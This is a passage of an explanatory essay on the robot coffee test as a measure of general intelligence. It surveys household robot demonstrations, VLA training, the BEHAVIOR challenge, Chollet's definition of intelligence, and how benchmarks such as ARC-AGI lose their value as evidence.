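How much the robot knows beforehand matters just as much. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of household tasks for robots, specifies this in detail. In one task, the coffee machine and cup are already in place, and the robot only has to press a button to start the coffee and again to stop it, while the lighting changes or flashes. In the open-ended scenarios, such as hosting guests, the robot gets a general request and has to work out the subtasks itself. But it also receives a "household memory" of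 the residents' preferences and where they store things, so it would hardly need to search for the mugs.

Adams and colleagues expect that a ten-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in various homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of others. This is a guess, but it suggests a pass mark and how much training to allow a robot. The training limit is hard to apply, since the child has also had ten years of opening doors and carrying cups. A tester could at least report how many kitchens the robot had practised in.

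Neither version mentions teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person. A hidden operator would supply the intelligence that the test is supposed to detect. A robot whose software runs on a distant server needs an internet connection, which could also carry an operator's commands, so the tester would have to monitor that connection or make the robot work offline.

### Why passing might require general intelligence

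The Foresight post argues that engineers could give a robot a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but could not program the movements for every combination of machine, worktop and container. The robot would therefore have to learn from practice and apply what it had learned to new cases. The post adds that if someone only wanted coffee, building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper than programming all these skills by hand. It concludes that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot with general learning skills.

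Such a robot could learn "any similar domestic chore", according to both the post and the article. This conclusion is much narrower than the test's reputation suggests, because a robot could master every household chore without being able to follow a legal argument. In another post, the Foresight Institute's *AI*, Hall describes the test as simply a short way to convey how much complexity and adaptability is needed.

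People often support the test with an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that our ancestors evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we find it hard. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program fits this pattern, since it could pass IQ tests but could not see or move.

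Moravec's observation is a good reason not to judge a test for machines by how hard it feels to people, but it doesn't show that tasks that are hard for machines require general intelligence. Squirrels climb, grip, search and remember where they buried food, but few people would call them generally intelligent. If evolution produced these skills separately from abstract reasoning, engineers may be able to do so too. Charcoal Design replied similarly to Wozniak's claim that a pet is smarter than any computer. A dog dealt with the physical world better than any robot of 2007, but the blogger considered it a specialised problem-solver that could never learn chess.

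The claim that there is no practical shortcut is also risky. MIRI gives the example of the self-driving car, which an AI researcher in the 1960s might well have taken as a sign of AGI. But Google's early driverless cars relied on "cheats" that such a researcher might not have thought of, including precise maps of almost every road they would use.

### A robot trained in a million kitchens

Engineers cannot map every kitchen in advance, but a company could train a robot in a million real and simulated kitchens and reward it only for making coffee. If the robot could then make coffee in nearly every new home but couldn't make tea, it would pass the test without having general intelligence.

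The economic argument rests on the assumption that nobody would pay for such a robot. That assumption was reasonable in 2009, when engineers expected to program most of the skills by hand. Training from recordings and simulations changes the cost, and publicity also gives companies a reason to pass a famous test. In 2007 Charcoal Design had already objected that a robot need not learn as a person does, because its makers can do the learning for it. The blogger's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov after its programmers had learned from its mistakes.

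A defender of the test can reply that a robot able to make only coffee is hard to imagine. To succeed in unfamiliar kitchens, it would have to open cupboards, recognise containers, pour liquids and recover from spills, and most of these skills should also help it make tea. That is probably right, and a tester can check by having the householder ask for tea after the coffee, then for help finding the cat, then for an explanation of why the kitchen light doesn't work. If the robot fails at all of these, its success with coffee was weak evidence of any wider ability.

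Adams and colleagues proposed a similar remedy. They worried that a list of specific tasks would encourage developers to build a "big switch" between specialised programs, like the one in the IQ-solving programs. They therefore recommended a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in a setting that the developers could not know in advance.

### A language model with borrowed hands

Phil, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic released in 2025. Starting just inside the front door of his London flat, he sent the model photographs and followed its directions. When it asked which way the kitchen was, he told it to work that out.

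Claude sent him to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before it found the kitchen. There it mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle and a blue Thermos mug for a French press. It also told him to take down a jar of cocoa that was next to the instant coffee. But it asked for a photograph of the jar before going on, so it noticed the mistake and found the coffee.

Phil had a kettle, but it was on a part of the counter that Claude never asked to see. Once Claude had correctly identified the saucepan, it told him to boil the water in that. He turned the knob on the gas stove and reported that he could hear gas but saw no flame. Claude told him to turn it off immediately, then had him look for a lighter. It also confused two of the burners, and Phil eventually moved the pan himself. He ended up with a cup of black instant coffee, which he found perfectly okay after adding milk and sugar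 without Claude's help.

Phil thought that Claude relied too much on things it had already seen and explored too little. He also gave it more help than a strict tester would, for example by guessing what an unclear direction meant and by mentioning that there was no kettle in the photographs. One reader counted three mistakes from which Claude could not have recovered alone, in a job that might take an experienced person seven minutes. If such mistakes occur at a constant rate of three in seven minutes, the chance of working for t minutes without one is

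P(no such mistake) = e^(−3t/7)

This gives a 50 percent chance of success for a job of about 1.6 minutes and a 5 percent chance for the full seven minutes. The reader warned that the data were extremely bad because they came from a single attempt.

Another reader repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a smaller, less cluttered flat and reported that it made no real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse, and the reader did not finish that run. Nobody tried the experiment with a person giving the directions, which is harder than people might expect. A reader who gives technical support for industrial equipment said it once took 20 minutes to discover that a customer's network cable was missing.

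Two flats are too few to estimate a success rate, but the Gemini run suggests that a language model from 2025 could already do much of the searching, recognising and planning in the coffee test. Phil did the rest, and the model did not have to tell him how to walk down the hall without hitting the walls, unscrew the jar, or pour boiling water without scalding himself.

### Whether physical skill belongs to intelligence

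A person paralysed from the neck down could not pass the coffee test, because the rules forbid physical help, but this would not show that they lacked general intelligence. With Phil carrying out their instructions, they could have directed the job at least as well as Claude did. A failure therefore means little until the tester knows at which step it happened. Dropping the mug after finding everything suggests a problem with physical control, while looking for coffee in the bathroom suggests a problem with reasoning or knowledge.

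This case supports those who leave physical skill out of their definition of AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A result that depends on the body can also mislead. If the same software fails with one gripper and passes with a better one, the difference comes from the gripper. Adams and colleagues also included a scenario that needs no body, in which an AI system attends a real high school class through a virtual world. The system does not have to process video, recognise speech or keep its balance, and hidden staff can do the perceiving for it if necessary.

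Moving well takes more than good hardware. To pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, a robot has to predict how the liquid will flow and adjust the tilt as it pours. A contributor to Consciousness Online, an internet philosophy conference, argues that if recognising and manipulating things count as cognitive capacities, we will need a robot and not just a computer. The contributor adds that at least some sensors and motors are also necessary for understanding in the philosopher John Searle's sense, meaning something that a program cannot get merely by manipulating symbols.

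The paralysed person is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires working hands. The example is weaker against the claim that intelligence requires some contact with the world, because that person can still see and hear, and may remember years of handling cups. The dispute is partly about whether a model that receives photographs has enough of this contact.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a more demanding household job, caring for an elderly person at home, as an example of what an AGI should be able to do. A robot doing this job may arrive with extensive general knowledge about homes and families, but it has to adapt quickly to one person and one house, and keep adapting as the person ages. The work requires physical skill, but also memory and judgement over months or years, which making a single cup of coffee hardly tests.

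Testers can find out whether a robot failed because of its body or its software by having a person operate the same robot by remote control in the same kitchen. They don't need to agree on a definition of intelligence first. If the person manages to make coffee, the body is good enough, and the robot's failure without an operator must come from its software. If the person fails too, the robot's failure is no evidence about its intelligence. People who exclude physical skill from AGI could still object that the software failed only at pouring, so testers should also record which step went wrong.

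### Furniture instead of coffee

Gary Marcus promoted another household task, the flat-pack furniture challenge, in which a robot follows the assembly instructions. This is easier to standardise than the coffee test because every robot can have an identical kit and an examiner can check the result screw by screw. The organisers can also design a new piece for each round, so that no robot has practised on it. Assembly tests long sequences of actions particularly well, since a panel fitted the wrong way round at step 3 may not cause a problem until step 12.

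A robot assembling flat-pack furniture has everything it needs in the box, including instructions. It doesn't have to search a stranger's home, ask anyone what they would like, or find a substitute for a missing kettle, as it might when making coffee. A simple kit may not even require instructions. In 2013, a team of robots at MIT assembled a small IKEA table in ten minutes by working out the order of the steps from the shapes of the parts, although the robots were far from generally intelligent.

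## What robots can do in unfamiliar homes

As of early December 2026, nobody has shown a robot passing a fair version of the coffee test. Some robots can make coffee, and others can do chores in homes they have never seen. To pass, a single robot would have to make coffee in a home it has never seen, without a remote operator, and then do it again in other homes.

### Robots that have made coffee

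In March 2025 the University of Edinburgh (2025) announced a robotic arm with seven joints that can prepare coffee in a busy kitchen. The Engineer reports that it interprets verbal instructions, searches for a mug, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and measures out the ground coffee. Opening unfamiliar drawers is part of the coffee test, but the test also requires a robot to enter a home and find the kitchen, which an arm cannot do.

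Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, makes espresso. TechSpot describes it working in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, where it filled the machine's metal filter basket with ground coffee and pressed the coffee down.

The most detailed evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops software for many kinds of robot. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a model the company announced in April 2026. Robots running it made double espressos, which involved locking the filter into the machine, running the water through and putting the cup on a saucer. They also scooped beans into a grinder and pressed the plunger of a French press. The company had trained the model to make espresso but had collected no robot data on pressing a plunger. Its robots often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on trained tasks and 60 to 80 percent on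 untrained ones.

*Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes the newest cooking demonstration, a video in which a humanoid robot makes a burger and tidies up afterwards in one continuous take.

| Demonstration | Was the place new to the robot? | Who controlled it? | Attempts and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm makes coffee | Some drawer mechanisms were | Its own software | Unclear |
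| Memo makes espresso | Unclear | Unclear | One demonstration |
| π0.7 makes espresso | No sign that it was | Its own software | Success rates on trained tasks often above 90 percent |
| π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms | Yes | Its own software, with people supplying the instructions | 14 scenarios, with a high success rate |
| Tau humanoid makes a burger | Unclear | Unclear | One take |

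A robot filmed making coffee in a familiar kitchen has not passed the test, because it doesn't have to search for anything or work out how an unfamiliar machine operates. Physical Intelligence has written that impressive demonstrations typically work only in a specific environment, often because the developers collected training data there or somewhere very similar. Some of this training is so repetitive that one man who trains humanoids by remote control can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

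A video also leaves out the failures. A continuous take like Tau's can't combine the best parts of several attempts, but it can still be the best of many attempts. If a robot succeeds one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Tau's video also runs at up to four times normal speed, so five minutes on screen could be 20 minutes of work.

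### How the robot turns a request into movement

Many of the leading household robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Engineers usually start with a model that can already interpret pictures and text, then train it to control a robot. For example, the VLA π0.7 is built on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters. A smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements.

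When someone gives the robot a job, the full system works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the request, such as "clean the kitchen", along with the camera images and a list of earlier subtasks. It writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should see when the subtask is complete. The picture can show details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The system makes a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
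3. The VLA combines the subtask and the picture with the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It predicts the next 50 small movements, which take about a second on most of the company's robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 to 25 of these movements, and the VLA predicts again from new images.

The robot predicts often enough to react if a mug starts to slip. But the VLA receives at most six past images from each camera, taken a second apart, which is a much shorter visual memory than a coffee test requires. To avoid searching the same cupboard twice, the robot would have to rely mainly on the planning model and its list of earlier subtasks.

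VLAs learn largely by imitation. People operate robots remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the model until it gives the recorded movements a high probability. Physical Intelligence added data from earlier models' attempts, first-person videos of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web.

Many of the recordings show slow or clumsy work, which a model would normally learn to copy, so the company labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, the model trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-quality recordings, while a version trained without the labels could get worse. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws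 included* reports that the company considers this training method more important than the model's architecture.

### Chores in homes outside the training data

*Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, describes how an earlier model, π0.5, tidied bedrooms. It was trained on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it did almost as well as a model trained on data from the new homes themselves, though it often failed on the first try.

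Other researchers have found π0.5 less adaptable. *APT* (2026) compares it with a rival model in 110 real-world trials. π0.5 was reliable with familiar objects but did much worse as the researchers introduced new objects, then new containers, then new surroundings, and it sometimes picked up the wrong thing. The researchers were presenting the rival model, so they had a reason to choose tests on which π0.5 would do badly. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24 percent on tasks it hadn't been trained on. On tasks it had been trained on, its results ranged from 100 percent for taking meat off a grill to zero for placing cups on a holder.

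Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions, one after another, for jobs such as tidying up or wiping a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions correctly than the company's earlier models did. The test doesn't measure planning very well, because people had already divided each job into steps. Six rooms are also a small sample of the world's homes.

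Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model could use an appliance that was not in its robot data. Simply asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because the job had too many stages. A person then coached the robot with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". After the researchers trained the planning model on these sessions, the robot did the job nearly as well without a coach. A guest using an unfamiliar coffee machine has to do a similar job without being coached first.

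It is hard to establish how new these tasks were to the model, because its training data included similar appliances in videos of people and in recordings from other research groups. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may appear elsewhere in their data under other labels, and that the model may mainly be recombining them. They regard such recombination as the essence of generalization. A person who works out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine is probably also recombining familiar skills.

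Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do a range of tasks in February 2026, two months before π0.7 appeared. They placed folding laundry and tidying a bedroom in the category "validated in lab". Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash had "significant limits in lab". Cooking simple meals and assembling IKEA furniture were at an "early research stage". In the best furniture assembly demonstration they found, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

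They advise against assuming a skill will transfer to a new place unless someone has shown that it does. DYNA Robotics' robots, for example, folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and one robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 percent success rate. These results are strong evidence of reliability, but towels and napkins are much more uniform than a family's laundry.

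### Partial credit and finished jobs

Making coffee takes many steps, and one failure can ruin the result. Suppose a robot must complete ten steps and succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, it will finish the job about 60 percent of the time.

A tester could also give partial credit for each completed step. If the job ends at the first failure, the robot will complete on average

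(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) / 10 ≈ 0.76

of the steps. The same robot can therefore have a score of 95, 76 or 60 percent, depending on what the tester counts. To finish nine jobs out of ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99 percent of the time.

The robot could finish many more jobs if it recovered from some of its mistakes. If it noticed half of its failures and fixed 95 percent of those, its success rate per step would rise to 97.4 percent, and it would finish about 77 percent of its jobs instead of 60 percent.

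The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), an annual competition hosted by Stanford, measures partial and full success. It takes place in a simulator, where each team's software controls a two-armed robot on wheels. The 2026 edition had 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The teams received 200 recordings of people doing each task by remote control, about 1,950 hours across all tasks. People averaged about six minutes per task, and the robot had one and a half times as long.

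The partial score is the share of a task's goals that are met when the attempt ends, such as the food being in the fridge and the fridge door being closed. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's organisers test the leading entries on hidden versions of the tasks. The rules allow one attempt at each version and forbid teams from assembling a submission from the best of repeated runs, which the makers of a promotional video are free to do.

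| Entry | Tasks | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Second place, 2026 | 100 | 61.5% | 41.2% |
| Ninth place, 2026 (public test) | 100 | 44.6% | 27.3% |

The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry in 2026, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth. The 2026 runner-up completed more than three times the share of tasks that the 2025 winner did, despite a tighter time limit. Half of the 2026 tasks were new, so the two years are not exactly comparable, but this is clearly fast progress. The runner-up still failed to finish most of its attempts.

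A robot can finish one task far more often than another even when the two have the same partial score. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists a partial score of 0.700 over ten attempts for both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom. The robot fully cooked the pie seven times, so it must have scored nothing on the other three attempts. It finished the bathroom only twice and averaged 62.5 percent of the goals on the other eight attempts. Only finished jobs count in a coffee test, because partly made coffee is no use to the person who asked for it.

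He and colleagues say long tasks are hard because small movement errors build up and the same view can require different actions at different stages. A closed fridge, for example, may look the same before and after the robot has put the food away. They and the Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won in 2025, therefore each added a component that estimates how far the task has progressed.

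BEHAVIOR is a good test of whether a robot can finish long jobs, but it provides little evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar home. The 2026 competition used only seven simulated houses, and the teams had recordings of every task, whereas a robot in a coffee test would have no recordings of the householder's kitchen.

### Remote operators in practice

Some household robots are already on the market, including 1X's humanoid NEO, which costs $20,000, or $500 a month. Rivière and Denain report that NEO has watered plants in a demonstration, but apparently not autonomously. If it wasn't acting autonomously, the demonstration is evidence of what the robot's body can do, but not its software.

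Remote operators also help robots that mostly work by themselves. Rivière and Denain cite Loki Robotics's published claim that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, with operators taking over in many unusual situations. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports that a San Francisco company now offers cleaning by humanoid robots in people's homes. Testers need to know whether the robot or an operator is in control, though customers may not mind as long as the floor is clean.

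Even occasional help can affect a large share of jobs. If a robot needs an operator for 5 percent of its steps, and each job has ten steps, a person will take part in about 40 percent of jobs. The robot's company could truthfully report that the robot did 95 percent of the steps and that every job was finished. But the robot would fail a coffee test about four times in ten because it needed help. Companies would show much more clearly what their robots can do if they published how many jobs the robots finished without intervention.

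To compare its π0.7 model with people, Physical Intelligence asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of them had folded shirts with those arms before, and the company had no laundry data from the arms. In 30 attempts, the operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time, with help from the image generator. The model therefore folded shirts with unfamiliar arms about as well as skilled people did on their first few tries, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

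### Broader ability or more household data

Robots could improve at household tasks by getting better at dealing with anything new, or just by training on more recordings of household tasks. Only the first kind of improvement would make a robot's success at making coffee good evidence of wider ability.

Some results suggest that more data and training help. π0.5 could tidy new homes after training on about a hundred others. Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and a humanoid robot using it succeeded 91 percent of the time in real interiors it had not seen, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). Larchenko and colleagues, who include members of the team that won BEHAVIOR in 2025, raised their partial score on the same 50 tasks from 0.260 to 0.371. They had no new recordings of those tasks and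 worked mostly on training the model longer and more efficiently, though it also learned 50 other tasks.

An experiment with π0.7 helps to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on tasks it had not trained on. More recordings of one man pouring the same cup of coffee would therefore probably help less than recordings of many different jobs. The result partly supports both explanations, since the broader ability came from household data, but only because the data was varied.

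Stronger evidence for broader ability comes from language models that control robots directly. For 14 of the BEHAVIOR tasks, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their VLA with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and gave it software tools for looking around and moving the robot. Its average partial score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. They had picked these tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap would be smaller across all 100. Astra had also practised on training versions of the tasks. Even so, the general-purpose model did far better than the VLA on tasks that the VLA had not learned well from thousands of hours of household recordings.

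He and colleagues report that another team used Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37 percent of them, with one attempt at each. This is close to the runner-up's 41.2 percent, although the team ran the test itself and first prepared notes for Astra from the recorded demonstrations. Preparation and execution together averaged more than 400 minutes per task. That is too slow for everyday chores such as making coffee, but the result shows that general knowledge and reasoning can now make up for a lot of missing robot training.

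Robots now have most of the separate abilities that the coffee test requires. The language model Claude directed much of the search for a mug and a kettle when Phil acted as its hands in his London flat, and π0.7 can operate an espresso machine. But nobody has demonstrated a robot that combines these abilities reliably across many unfamiliar homes.

In May 2026, users of Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance that a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029 at 73 percent. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) gives 2034 as experts' median prediction, without naming the survey. That prediction is for a stricter test, in which the robot has to make coffee in three unfamiliar places without any mistakes. A robot that could make coffee without mistakes in 70 percent of homes would pass the stricter test only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so the two groups may disagree less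 about robots' abilities than their forecasts suggest.

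## Why tests stop telling general from specialised systems

If a robot passes the coffee test in 2028, that will be weaker evidence of general intelligence than it would have been in 2009, because companies now train robots on thousands of hours of household recordings. IQ puzzles similarly became weaker evidence when a student wrote a short Perl program to solve them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, explained why this happens in general.

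### Skill without generality

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. Engineers can increase a program's skill at a task by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by giving it more training data. Either method may raise the program's score without making it better at anything else.

A program could store situations from a video game along with the right move for each, then handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. It would hardly generalize at all, but if its makers could generate unlimited practice games, it would always find a close match and play very well. OpenAI Five, a real program, learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable winning strategies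 within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill across a range of tasks from the same built-in knowledge and experience. Tasks count for more the less they resemble what the system has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and spend an hour on each of a hundred unfamiliar games, the one that ends up playing better across the games is more intelligent, even if a program that has practised one of them for years can beat it at that game.

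People also prepare for tests, but their scores can still be evidence of general intelligence because they can only prepare so much. Law graduates spend months studying for the bar exam, and nobody thinks this makes their licences worthless. Chollet argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it. Someone who practised ten hours a day for 60 years would accumulate 25 years of play, and OpenAI Five had 1,800 times as much. Examiners worry about preparation when it gets too close to the test itself, which is why psychologists avoid giving someone the same IQ test twice in quick succession.

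In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) object to the emphasis on efficiency. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one. That is true of chess, but if both had to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

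Chollet's argument about tests does not depend on his definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a very broad collection of skills still needs to know whether a system's skill extends beyond the tasks in the test. A score gives little reason to think it does if engineers achieved it by giving the system training data or built-in knowledge for those tasks.

### How a pass loses its weight

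Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general and the other 900 are specialised, so a system picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being general. If 90 percent of the general systems and 5 percent of the specialised ones pass a test, the passes come from 90 general systems and 45 specialised ones. The chance that a system is general, given that it passed, is

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67%

Now suppose that engineers get better at building specialised systems, and 80 percent of them pass. The test still has the same questions, and 90 general systems still pass, but so do 720 specialised ones:

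90 / (90 + 720) ≈ 11%

A pass now raises the probability that a system is general by only about one percentage point, which makes the test almost useless for identifying general systems. A failure is still some evidence that a system is not general. Ten general systems and 180 specialised ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

Nobody knows what share of specialised systems would pass a given test. Testers can get some idea by building a specialised system and giving it the test, as researchers did with the Perl program and IQ puzzles.

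### Leaks, ceilings, old norms and practice

A test can become outdated in several ways, and each needs a different fix. If questions have leaked into training data, as some bar exam questions may have, examiners can write new ones of the same type. If systems already score close to the maximum, examiners need harder questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced a very difficult exam partly because language models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Harder questions may only postpone the problem, since Gemini models soon reached 100 percent on several subtests of the AIQ Benchmark.

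Test norms go out of date even when only people take the test. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the groups that publishers had used to norm American IQ tests between 1932 and 1978. Later groups scored higher than earlier ones, by a total of 13.8 points, or about 0.3 points a year. Psychologists have since found this rise, known as the Flynn effect, in many countries, although scores have more recently fallen in some, including Norway. The usual explanations for the rise include better schooling, nutrition and health, and more familiarity with abstract puzzles.

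Publishers therefore re-norm their tests by giving them to a new sample of people and setting that sample's average to 100. If scores rise by 0.3 points a year, the average American would have scored about 105 on the WAIS-IV by the time its successor appeared 16 years later. Someone who scores 72 on the old norms might score 67 on the new ones, which can affect a diagnosis of intellectual disability because the usual cut-off is about 70.

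Old norms also inflate machines' scores. Abdelkarim and colleagues gave language models a home IQ test from 1996. If American scores had kept rising at the rate Flynn found, the test's norms would have been almost nine points too generous by 2025, and the best models' visual IQ of 103 would have been below the 2025 average. But old norms usually matter less for machines than leaked test material or practice.

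Training aimed at a test's format is harder to correct for than leaked questions, because writing new questions of the same type doesn't help. A company can have a model write and solve thousands of similar problems, check the answers, train it on the correct solutions, and repeat. After millions of practice problems, almost any new question will resemble one the model has seen, even if no test questions have leaked.

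### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to make it hard for a system to score well through extensive training data or built-in knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorized answers don't help, and the rules require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

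The first set, from 2019, stayed difficult for language models for five years. Chollet, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times the computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

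ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. It also measures how efficiently the player learns. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the score for the level is roughly

(h / a)²

A system scores 25 percent if it needs twice as many actions as the person, and 1 percent if it needs ten times as many.

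| Test | Score near launch | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3: 3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% (December 2025); GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard setup | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026); GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, Claude Fable 5.2: 79% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | None at launch | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026); GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% (November 2026) |

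The 3 percent comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests. The launch scores for the games are in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz gives the figure for Fable in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent.

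The ARC Prize Foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles, deliberate or not, contributed to the rising scores on the first two sets. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the format, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

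For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games substantially different from the 25 public ones, and kept software written for the games off its official leaderboard. An early experiment shows why. Software that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues later raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13 to 95 percent on the public games without changing the model (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026), so much of the skill came from the people who wrote the software.

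This criticism does not apply to GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, but contains no strategies for the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it was wrong to expect people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

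Systems built for the contest now do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries that scored 87 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. The entries start from an openly available language model, so they are not specialised in the way a chess engine is. But Frieder compressed the model, trained versions of it on recorded attempts and organised the system around the two tests. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence of generality than it would have been in March 2026.

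Rising scores can also mean that systems are becoming more general. When Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent, ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better reasoning, according to The Decoder. If that is right, the test worked as intended until it became too easy for the best models. The ARC scores would look the same whether the systems had become more general or had been prepared for the test, so testers have to give the same systems unfamiliar tasks that nobody has prepared them for.

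### The charge that critics move the goalposts

When a machine passes a test, critics often say that the test never required intelligence. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described a "chorus of critics" saying "that's not thinking" whenever a computer learned to do something new. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a thought experiment from the writer's friend, who suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

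ARC-AGI seems to fit this pattern. Its makers have replaced it twice in seven years, and they call the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". After GPT-6 Astra's result, they said they were already exploring what the next test should measure. A developer could fairly ask whether any score would satisfy them.

Chollet replies that the critics' mistake was to assume, before any machine had passed the test, that a machine would need the same abilities people use. In 1973 Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities to play chess, but Deep Blue showed that a machine does not need them. Someone who gives up chess as a test for this reason has learned that chess can be played without these abilities, and has not changed what they mean by intelligence.

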